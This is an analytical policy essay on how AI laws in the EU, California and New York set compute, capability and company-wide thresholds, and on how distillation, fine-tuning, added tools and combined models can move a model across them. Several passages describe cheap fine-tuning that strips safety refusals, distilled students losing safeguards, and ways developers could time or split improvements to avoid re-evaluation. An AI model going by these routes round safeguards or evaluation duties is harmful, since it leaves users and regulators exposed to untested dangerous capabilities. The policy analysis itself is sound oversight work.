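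The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. In September 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A developer can therefore release a better model without moving closer to a compute threshold. Epoch's estimate doesn't show that GPT-5 escaped any duty, because a model can use less compute than its predecessor and still be well above the threshold.

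An official quoted by Pinsent Masons, a law firm, said that many models had probably passed the EU threshold, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The threshold may therefore cover too many unremarkable models and still miss some advanced ones.

Correcting those two errors would mean moving the threshold in opposite directions. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^25 in two years and 5 × 10^24 in three. If lawmakers worry about a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, they would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover it. But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If those models use more compute each year, the threshold should rise, or it will cover models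 that have fallen far behind. A single threshold can't do both, but lawmakers could set a higher one and still cover efficient models below it through designation, provided that officials use it.

Political pressure in Europe has mostly been to raise the threshold. The journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission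 still hadn't committed to an update, even though it thought tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

### Counting ability directly

A *capability threshold* is a level of tested or judged ability at which a developer must add safeguards. For example, a company might decide to restrict who can use a model and guard its parameters more closely if the model gives a biology student substantial help in making a dangerous virus. The large developers adopted such frameworks voluntarily before California required them.

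SB 53 makes large frontier developers define thresholds for abilities that could pose a *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes such as cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. Each developer sets its own thresholds and chooses how to test whether a model has reached them.

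A capability threshold measures danger much more directly than a compute threshold does, and a developer can't get under it just by training more efficiently. But it is easier to manipulate. A developer could choose an undemanding test, stop testing after a few failed attempts, or raise the threshold when a model is about to reach it. A poor test result may mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough, and the result can change when they give the model better tools.

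SB 53 limits some of these options. A large developer must follow its own framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. No official has to approve the thresholds, so a developer can set them high from the start and comply fully while doing little.

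### Regulating the company instead

Another proposal, *entity-based regulation*, would count by company. Officials might add up everything a company and its affiliates spend on AI research or training in a year, and apply safety duties to the whole company once the total passes a threshold. The developer with four models of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could no longer avoid the duties by keeping the models separate. A company that found a more efficient way to train models would also remain covered unless its total spending fell below the threshold.

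A company-wide duty makes particular sense when the danger comes from how a company behaves. For example, thieves might steal an unreleased model because the company's security is poor, or staff might give a model too much freedom inside the company's own systems. Rules about security and internal use can apply before any one model passes a certain size.

The main objection is that a company's size can be a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are. A small laboratory may build a dangerous model on a modest budget, and a rich company may train only harmless ones. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need another law. Entity-based regulation would also rely heavily on the control test, because a company could move its most sensitive research into a venture that it finances but doesn't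 formally control.

California's current law, SB 53, combines compute and revenue thresholds, but revenue matters only once a company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company with $100 billion in revenue that kept every model at 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under SB 53 as a frontier developer. An entity-based threshold would cover that company, and lawmakers could keep a compute or capability test alongside it for small laboratories with unusually powerful models.

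## Does a distilled or modified AI model inherit its parent's duties?

A distilled or modified model usually doesn't inherit its parent's duties unless the same company made both models or a second company did a great deal of further training. The EU has the most detailed rules on *derivative models*, meaning models made from existing ones. New York's legislature passed a clause on distilled models in 2025 and replaced it in 2026 with a definition based on California's.

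### How a student learns from a teacher

In *fine-tuning*, a developer further trains an existing model on new examples, such as legal questions with good answers. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate answers generated by another, the teacher. The student can be untrained, or it can be an existing model, in which case distillation is also a kind of fine-tuning.

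Distillation takes little compute because the teacher model's developer has already done the trial and error. Before a model can solve hard mathematics problems, it may have to attempt each one many times while its developer rewards the attempts that work. A student model is trained only on the successful solutions.

In early 2025, a team led by Niklas Muennighoff of Stanford University collected 1,000 questions, many of them mathematical, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. They used this data to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Before it, the model solved 8 of 30 problems from a difficult American school competition. Afterwards it solved 15, or 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer.

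The European Commission's guidelines include a formula for estimating compute from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If the chips ran at half speed, as in the Commission's own examples, the fine-tuning took

16 × 1,560 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

Alibaba had trained the original model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost 300,000 times as much compute.

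DeepSeek published a more informative comparison alongside its R1 model in January 2025. It fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1's help. It also trained one of them by trial and error, without a teacher.

| Model | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
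| The same 32-billion model, trained without a teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The larger student learned much more from R1 than from its own practice, but it still trailed R1, by more in science than in mathematics. The smallest student did little better in science than random guessing among four answers, which would score 25%. Worked answers can teach a method, but a small model probably can't store all the facts it would need. DeepSeek also concluded that a developer trying to surpass the best existing models may still need a stronger starting model and large-scale training.

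Whether these shortfalls matter to a regulator depends on the duty's purpose. A student model that is worse than its teacher at most tasks may still be capable of a dangerous one.

### The one-third rule

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, points out that the AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a modified model or which modifications create a new one. The Commission tries to settle both questions in its guidelines, which treat the original provider differently from everyone else.

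Further training by the original provider, or by someone acting on its behalf, never creates a new model under the guidelines. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that developers constantly make small changes, and that it is currently hard to say which ones matter enough to create a new model.

This rule can also help a provider. The Commission accepts that the grace period for models released before August 2025 may cover a version released today if it comes from the same pre-training run. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether two versions share a run, because developers rarely publish enough detail about their training.

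Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A company that uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it has no duties as a provider, while one that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk.

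If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company that used 8 × 10^24 would now be a provider. For other general-purpose models, it is about 3.3 × 10^22. If such a model took 9 × 10^24 to train, a modifier that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24, about 90 times the limit for a modifier that can't find or estimate the figure. A modifier near the lower limit therefore has a strong reason to find or estimate the original figure, and to prefer a high estimate.

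The Commission uses a proportion because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on an extra 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with 10 billion parameters and ten times as much for one with 100 billion. Under a fixed limit, a company modifying the larger model could become a provider when a company training the smaller model on the same data would not.

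However, a third is a very high threshold for a *significant change*. The Stanford team roughly doubled a model's score in competition mathematics with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that the one-third rule would allow. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards cheaply. In 2023, researchers led by Xiangyu Qi made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with many harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

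The best defence of the one-third rule is that it leaves the original provider responsible for small modifications. The Commission reasons that the provider can't foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the model's risks, which implies that the provider should anticipate smaller ones in its own risk assessment. This works reasonably well when customers can fine-tune a model only through the provider's own service, because the provider can inspect their training examples and close their accounts. The Commission notes that the provider's control over the parameters may even be a reason to treat it, rather than the customer, as the modifier. But a provider that has published the parameters can't stop people from removing the safeguards, even though it can predict that they will.

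### Two modifications in a row

The final guidelines also dropped an aggregation rule. Under the draft in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a company that modified a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would have had to add its own compute to the original total, if it knew or should have known that total. If the sum exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the company would have taken on the duties for models with systemic risk.

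Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Under the draft, the second company would have had to notify the Commission. Under the final text's indicative test, it isn't a provider, because its modification used only 22% as much compute as the original training, below the one-third cutoff. The first company's own model is still below the 10^25 threshold. This can happen whenever the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, since adding a third to 7.5 × 10^24 gives exactly 10^25.

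The final text doesn't combine modifications by different companies either. Suppose company A publishes a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Company B modifies it, using 30% as much compute, and company C then modifies B's version. C's limit depends on whether "the original model" means A's model or the version C received, which the guidelines don't specify.

| Modification | Compute used | Line if A's model is the original | Line if the version received is the original |
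|---|---|---|---|
| B, using 30% of A's total | 9 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| C, using 30% of A's total | 9 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| C, using 30% of the total in B's version | 1.17 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

If B and C each use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, neither becomes a provider on either reading. Together they have added 60% to the original compute, almost twice what one company could add without crossing the threshold. If C uses 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, it becomes a provider only on the first reading. The second reading also allows the chain to continue indefinitely. After three modifications, each adding 30% of the running total, the total compute would be 2.2 times the original, and nobody after A would have become a provider.

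If B hires C to do half the work, B would probably have to count both halves, because the AI Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed for it. It is harder to count the halves together when two independent companies do the work. The same is true of two subsidiaries that each claim to have acted alone, because the guidelines have no rule for affiliates here. The Commission could still argue that C's version is significantly different, since the one-third threshold is only indicative, but it would need evidence about the model's abilities.

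A chain like this is expensive for now. At the speed assumed above, 9 × 10^24 FLOP takes about five million H100-hours, which would probably cost $10 million or more to rent. The Commission believes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking, so it has time to add a sentence on successive modifications before many companies could exploit the gap.

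### A student trained from scratch

The one-third rule covers changes to an existing model, so it doesn't apply to a student model trained from scratch on a teacher model's answers. The student is a new model with its own compute total, which excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose the teacher has 500 billion parameters and took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A developer trains a blank student with 50 billion parameters on five trillion tokens. The teacher wrote one trillion of them, and the developer keeps them private. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one:

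- training the student: 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12 = 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP;
- writing the private data: 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP.

The student's total is 2.5 × 10^24, a quarter of the EU threshold. If the developer had to count the teacher's training too, the total would be 3.25 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold.

The compute used to generate the teacher's answers counts in this calculation no matter who owns the teacher. If the student's developer bought the answers from another company, the developer would have to guess how large the teacher was.

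Who owns the teacher may also affect whether a student inherits its duties. The Commission treats every version that descends from one provider's pre-training run as the same model, and its guidelines mention distillation among the techniques a provider may use to develop a model. If a student descends from its teacher in this sense, a developer that distils its own model keeps the teacher's duties, but a competitor that distils the same teacher does not, because its student comes from a different provider. However, a student trained from scratch also has a large pre-training run of its own, which is where the Commission says a new model begins. It seems more natural to treat that student as a new model, and to treat a student that starts as a trimmed copy of the teacher's parameters as descending from the teacher. Neither the guidelines nor the later answers settle the question.

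The Commission could still designate such a student, but only if its abilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models. DeepSeek's smaller students would probably have fallen short of that even in 2025.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act, as lawmakers first passed it, counted some distilled models as frontier models. The bill text on the New York State Senate's website defines a frontier model as one that meets the act's tests for compute and cost, or one produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model. According to the National Law Review, this meant using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The clause as passed covered only distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, a minimum that an earlier version lacked.

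The act imposed duties on large developers, meaning those that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on a student model and nothing on other frontier models would have made a frontier model but had no duties, while a laboratory that had already spent $300 million would have had duties for the same student. The clause would therefore have stopped large developers from avoiding the law through distillation, without burdening most small ones.

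However, the wording covered students of models that met the compute and cost tests, but not models distilled from those students. A large developer could have distilled its best model into a medium-sized one, then distilled that into the model it meant to sell. Only the first student would have been a frontier model, unless the second met the compute test itself. Each student would probably have been somewhat less capable than its teacher. The drafters could have closed this gap by covering models distilled "directly or indirectly".

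When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she criticized the bill in general for imposing broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The amending law, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and replaced it. MultiState reports that the new version follows California on which models the law covers. A National Law Review article listed distilled models as covered, but it appeared before lawmakers enacted the amendments. According to Morrison Foerster, a model's total under the final definition includes the original training run and any later modifications. The firm's account does not mention distillation.

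California's SB 53 uses the same approach, which is stricter than the EU's on fine-tuning and equally lenient on distillation. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it for an afternoon. The result is above the 10^26 threshold because the original run counts. The company could argue that it only adjusted a frontier model and never "trained" one, and a court might well agree, whereas the outcome would be clear under the EU's one-third rule. If the company instead distilled the same original into a blank student model, the student's compute count would start from zero in California, because the original was not modified.

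### Controls on weights and on answers

An American export rule of January 2025 had the same limitation. It restricted exports of the parameters, or *weights*, of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A foreign company could still pay for such a model's answers and train a student model on them, because this didn't involve exporting the weights. The US government abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with its main requirements.

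US lawmakers have since turned to distillation itself. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reports that a White House memorandum called foreign distillation campaigns a national security threat, and that a House committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. On 5 August, four senators introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*. The bill would require the government to identify the foreign organisations responsible for illegal distillation, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026).

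These bills address how a company obtained the answers, whereas an inheritance rule would depend on what the student model can do. A foreign company might face penalties for distilling a harmless model, while an American developer that distilled its own most dangerous model would be unaffected. The Center for Data Innovation supports the House bill in principle but thinks its definition of model extraction is too broad, partly because it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. Under such a definition, an AI company could change what the law prohibits by rewriting its own terms.

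### Proving where a model came from

Any rule about derived models also needs a way to prove that one model was derived from another. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses and other data about the requests.

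Such records can show who asked for the answers, but Anthropic couldn't see inside the companies' training runs to check how they used them. Sixteen million exchanges seem far too many for ordinary testing, so training is a plausible explanation. But Anthropic was accusing its competitors, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

DeepSeek had already answered a similar accusation about OpenAI's models. In material published with a *Nature* article in September 2025, it said it hadn't deliberately trained on the output of OpenAI's models, but that its web data included pages with many of their answers. This is hard to disprove because people often post chatbots' answers online. A model trained on those posts can pick up a rival's phrases, or even give the rival's name as its own, without its developer deliberately distilling the rival's model.

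A fine-tuned model is much easier to trace to its parent when investigators have the weights of both. Light fine-tuning changes most parameters only slightly, while two models trained separately from random starting points don't resemble each other in this way. A student model trained from scratch doesn't share any parameters with its teacher, so investigators have to compare answers instead. A company that suspects distillation could give suspicious accounts a few harmless but distinctive errors and check whether a rival's model repeats them, much as mapmakers used to add a fictional street to catch people copying their maps. The rival could defeat this by comparing answers from several teachers, and an honest customer with an unusual account might get wrong answers.

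Regulators can do better by asking for records. The Commission can require a provider to supply information, which might include its training data and its bills for using other companies' models. That would make an inheritance rule workable for companies that keep honest records and want to sell in Europe, but it wouldn't do much about a developer that publishes its model anonymously.

### What inheritance would cost

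The main argument for inherited duties is that a distilled model may keep its teacher's abilities but lose its safeguards, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. A developer who trains a student model only on the teacher's answers to chemistry problems can teach it chemistry without teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. If the teacher's developer had to test for such dangers, it seems odd to exempt the company that removed the safeguards.

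A rule that passed every duty to every modifier would mostly burden people who pose no new danger. Suppose a charity fine-tunes a large published model to translate medical leaflets into Welsh. If the charity inherited all the systemic-risk duties, it would have to test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The charity would probably give up or use a weaker model. Developers might also publish fewer models if their customers were afraid to modify them.

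The European Commission has tried to avoid this outcome. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning creates no provider duties, and that a company above the one-third line generally has to document only its own changes and the new training data. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls the duties of general-purpose model providers manageable. That seems fair for the documentation, but assessing systemic risk is much more work. The Commission's 2025 draft would have required a modifier in the systemic-risk tier to reassess the whole modified model.

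Lawmakers could make inheritance depend on what the modifier changed, not only on compute. A modifier might inherit safety duties only if it weakened the parent's safeguards or gave the model a dangerous ability. The parent's developer could supply a short test for both, and the modifier would run it once and file the result. But some of the most important tests contain information that could help someone make a weapon, so the developer would have to run those itself, and the modifier would have to hand over its model.

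New York's $5 million minimum is simpler and would spare nearly all small developers. But it would not have covered the Stanford team's model, because renting the chips for 26 minutes probably cost less than $100. A minimum low enough to cover that model would also cover almost every hobbyist. For modifications this cheap, lawmakers have to rely mostly on the parent model's developer to test what other people could easily add or remove before it publishes the weights.

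## What if a capability appears only with added tools or several models together?

A model's test score depends on the software around it and the time it has to work. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test called ARC-AGI-3 with one set of software and 99.9% with another. If a reporting duty began at 80%, only the second result would trigger it. A developer can therefore take a model past a capability threshold after testing it, without further training. Combining several models can have the same effect.

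### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out each game's rules and goal by making moves, and it scores higher if it needs few moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results under two *harnesses*, the scaffolding around a model during a test. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, but not its private reasoning. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features for long tasks, which preserve the private reasoning between moves and summarise the record when it grows too long.

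ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much Astra reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. At any one setting, OpenAI's features added between about 36 and 80 points. Under the standard harness, more reasoning raised the score from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum, but it made almost no difference with OpenAI's features. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so a tester couldn't have found the missing ability just by spending more on the standard harness.

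OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the model's poor results to two features of the standard harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI measured this itself and benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra suggest the same effect.

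ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies, and because it thinks a truly general AI should manage without special help. A regulator who wants to know what a model can do for its users should probably care more about the score from the other harness, since OpenAI uses that harness's features in its products.

Regulators could easily mistake a gain from the harness for a gain from the model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise over Sol's score.

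In a third setup, Astra could also write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. So nobody has to supply a model with every tool it will use, and access to a computer may be enough.

ARC-AGI-3 tests puzzle-solving, so the gains on tests of dangerous abilities could be smaller or larger. But the effect isn't limited to puzzles. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve models after their main training, including tools, better prompts and scaffolding. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute needed to match it. For most of the methods, that increase was more than fivefold, and for some it was more than twentyfold.

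Estimates like these are a problem for thresholds based on compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and adds scaffolding that helps on programming tasks as much as five times the training compute would. On those tasks the model would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but its counted compute would still be 4 × 10^24, because writing the scaffolding involves no training.

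### Allowing for tools that don't exist yet

Testers can reduce the problem by testing the model at its most capable from the start. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary policy on severe risks, staff test a model at its most capable settings, with the best scaffolding available and in a version that rarely refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the tests should also account for other people fine-tuning the model. One of the framework's highest thresholds, for cyberattacks, refers to "a tool-augmented model", so a low score without tools wouldn't show that a model was below that threshold.

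Testers can also show how performance changes with reasoning effort, as OpenAI did in a preview of its safety report on GPT-5.6. Readers can then see whether the model was still improving at the highest setting, in which case a longer run might have done better.

Nobody can test a model with tools that don't exist yet, so OpenAI treats any one-time test result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A *safety margin* allows for this by starting the reporting duty somewhat below the dangerous level of capability.

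Choosing the margin is difficult. Suppose the dangerous level is 80% and a tester has only the standard harness. Because better settings added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games, the tester treats any score of 55% or more as a crossing. That would catch Astra's 62.7% at maximum effort but narrowly miss its 54.8% at high effort, even though Astra's true gain was larger than 25 points at every effort setting. A wider margin would catch more models like Astra, but also some that would never reach 80% with any scaffolding, and their developers would have to add unnecessary safeguards.

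The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between the models the company had tested and the threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped such specifics in 2024, partly because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer.

The replacement, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), put the burden of proof on the company. Staff had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible improvements, such as scaffolding that a moderately well-funded group could build. If they couldn't, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

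OpenAI applied similar reasoning to Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the company's highest level for cyberattacks. This kind of margin doesn't depend on a made-up number, but it works only if the people who judge the evidence admit when they aren't sure.

### When must a developer test again?

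Better tools can use up a margin, so developers also need a *re-evaluation trigger*, a change that requires them to assess a model again. Early triggers used *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as well as FLOP. If a model improves as much as it would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute has risen fourfold.

OpenAI (2023) planned, in the first version of its framework, to run new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind aimed in its 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework* to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic set its threshold at a fourfold increase or three months of accumulated improvements such as scaffolding, and extended the three months to six in 2024.

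Recent versions rely much more on judgement. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, also has a rule on updates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company applies it.

| Policy | What triggers a new assessment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the last report unreliable, among other changes | An internal Safety Advisory Group, in unclear cases |
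| Anthropic, 2026 | Release of a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has publicly analysed; also a report on all public models every three to six months | The company; its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the reports |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regular tests, with alert levels meant to give warning before the next round | The company; its internal councils review the response to an alert |
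| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined"; also a check every six months for the most capable models | The provider, though the Commission can enforce the AI Act |

Companies had good reasons to move away from numbers. Anthropic found that testing every three months made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also had no way to measure the effect of better prompts and scaffolding, so it counted months instead. Elapsed time is a crude measure, because a new tool can change what a model does within a day, and six months may pass without any change.

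But outsiders can check a number much more easily than a judgement. In a history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or picking the best of several answers, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic considered the risk minimal in each case. It could identify the late tests and the missing buffer because the policy specified a deadline and the size of the buffer. It would be harder to show that a company was three days late in noticing that a model had become "significantly more capable".

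GovAI, a research organisation, welcomes Anthropic's new reports in its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its judgements were right.

The triggers also differ in how well they cover added tools. OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions "significant new features" on an existing model. As OpenAI describes it, the EU rule can apply when the company integrates a model into its other systems in a way that materially increases risk. Anthropic's trigger for an extra analysis applies when the company releases a model or finds that one in internal use poses significantly greater risks. If Anthropic gave a web browser to a model already on sale, it could apparently leave the new risks to its next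 regular report, up to six months later, though it could analyse them sooner.

In OpenAI's account of the EU rule, the company won't consider an update necessary at the six-month check if the model's abilities haven't materially changed since the last check, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception saves work on a report that will soon be out of date. But releases can be delayed, and a developer could put off an update for a long time by repeatedly expecting its next model within a month. The exception should expire after a month, even if the new model hasn't been released.

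Another approach is to review a model before it gets the tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training the company's most advanced models without live internet access and requiring one safety review before staff use them for practical work and another before release. If a developer reviews a model before giving it each new kind of access, nobody has to decide afterwards whether the change was significant. This is OpenAI's description of its own practice, though, and the company was rewriting its formal policy, the 2025 Preparedness Framework, in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

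### Several models in one system

Models combined can do things that none of them can do alone. Anthropic's 2024 plans for detecting misuse included a harmless example, in which a small, cheap model would scan conversations and a stronger model would examine anything suspicious. The small model might judge the hard cases badly, and the stronger one would be too expensive to run on every conversation, but together they could monitor a large service.

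Combining models helps more when they fail on different problems. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 problems. If they fail on the same 40, the pair also solves 60. If the second model solves 30 of the 40 that the first one misses, the pair could solve 90, provided there is a way to tell which answer is right. If the threshold were 80, each model would be below it, but the pair might be above it.

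The legal question is whether thresholds should apply to individual models or to whole systems. The AI Act treats a model as a component and a system as what someone builds by adding parts such as a user interface. The EU and California both count compute separately for each model, so a product made from several models below a threshold doesn't cross it just because the product is powerful.

Testers could evaluate the whole system that a company offers. They could then find out what the combination of models and tools does without knowing how much each model contributed. OpenAI's framework already covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. It gives "any agentic system" as an example, including important ones that only its staff use. An *agentic* system carries out tasks through a series of actions instead of just answering questions.

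Evaluating systems works less well when customers build their own. There are 45 ways to pair ten models and more than 1,000 ways to combine two or more of them, and the models may come from different companies. No developer can test every combination. A developer could test its new model with the strongest freely available models, since anyone could combine them on the day of release. For more unusual systems, the duty would have to fall on whoever builds them, and a small firm might not know that it had built anything dangerous.

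Lawmakers could instead add up the compute of models that a company offers together. This is simple to calculate, and it would put the developer with four models of 8 × 10^24 FLOP well over the EU threshold. The same method wouldn't work for test scores, because two models that each score 60% don't score 120% together. Adding up compute would also catch a company that sells a speech model, a translation model and two image models with no dangerous ability between them. It might therefore be more useful to treat a high total as a reason to test the combination than to impose all the duties at once.

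A rule of this kind would also have to define "together". A developer could sell two models under different names and leave customers to connect them. Lawmakers could treat models from the same corporate group as one system if they share an account or pass work to one another, but a group that wanted to stay below the threshold could have an independent company provide the software that connects them.

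The third option is to place the duty on the company, as in entity-based regulation. The company would then have to consider everything its models can do, alone or in combination, and officials wouldn't have to decide where one system ends. Anthropic's threshold for automated research works somewhat like this. The test is whether "our models" could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, so no single model has to do every job. An alternative test is whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress, however many models contributed.

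Anthropic's regular reports likewise cover all its public models and include an assessment of overall risk, although staff still assess the models individually or in groups of similar ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) takes a simpler approach to a family of models, placing all three, including the cheapest, at the company's High level for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risks. Combining the models therefore couldn't have avoided that level.

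It is probably best to require each company to look company-wide for dangerous combinations of its own products and to fully evaluate the systems it sells. Neither requirement would cover a system that a customer builds from several companies' models. If each developer has tested only its own model, the customer may be the first to see what the combination can do.

### Late improvement or deliberate timing?

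Suppose a developer tests a model in March, releases it in April, and adds a browser and a programming tool in May. Its engineers may have finished the tools in May, or they may have finished them in February and managers may have kept them out of the test so that the score would stay below a reporting threshold. Customers would see the same events either way.

Investigators would need internal evidence. They could check the dates on the code, look for unreported tests that used the tools, and compare the tested version with the one staff were using at the time. If half the company had been using the browser since February, the developer would have to explain why it tested the model without it. It might have a good explanation, such as that the tool was too unreliable to sell or that a different team built it without telling the testers.

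A rule that ignored motive would prevent most of these disputes. It could require developers to test each model with every tool that already works inside the company or that they plan to add before the next assessment, and to test again if they add anything they hadn't planned. The EU's two-year rule for mergers also ignores motive. An honest developer would run some tests earlier. A developer that wanted to time its tools around the test would have to hide them or lie about its plans, and officials can prove that more easily than why a product launched in May.

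A developer could also split an improvement into small steps. Suppose a model scores 62%, and five updates add four points each. No single update looks significant, but the model ends at 82%. Whether a trigger catches this depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares a new model with those whose risks it has already analysed in public, so small gains accumulate until it publishes another analysis. The six-month check under the EU Code, as OpenAI applies it, also measures the change since the last update to the model's report. OpenAI's own framework covers "incremental updates" with unexpectedly large gains but doesn't specify what to compare them with. If staff compared each update only with the previous one, the model could pass 80% without triggering a new assessment.

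## Have AI companies already kept products under a threshold?

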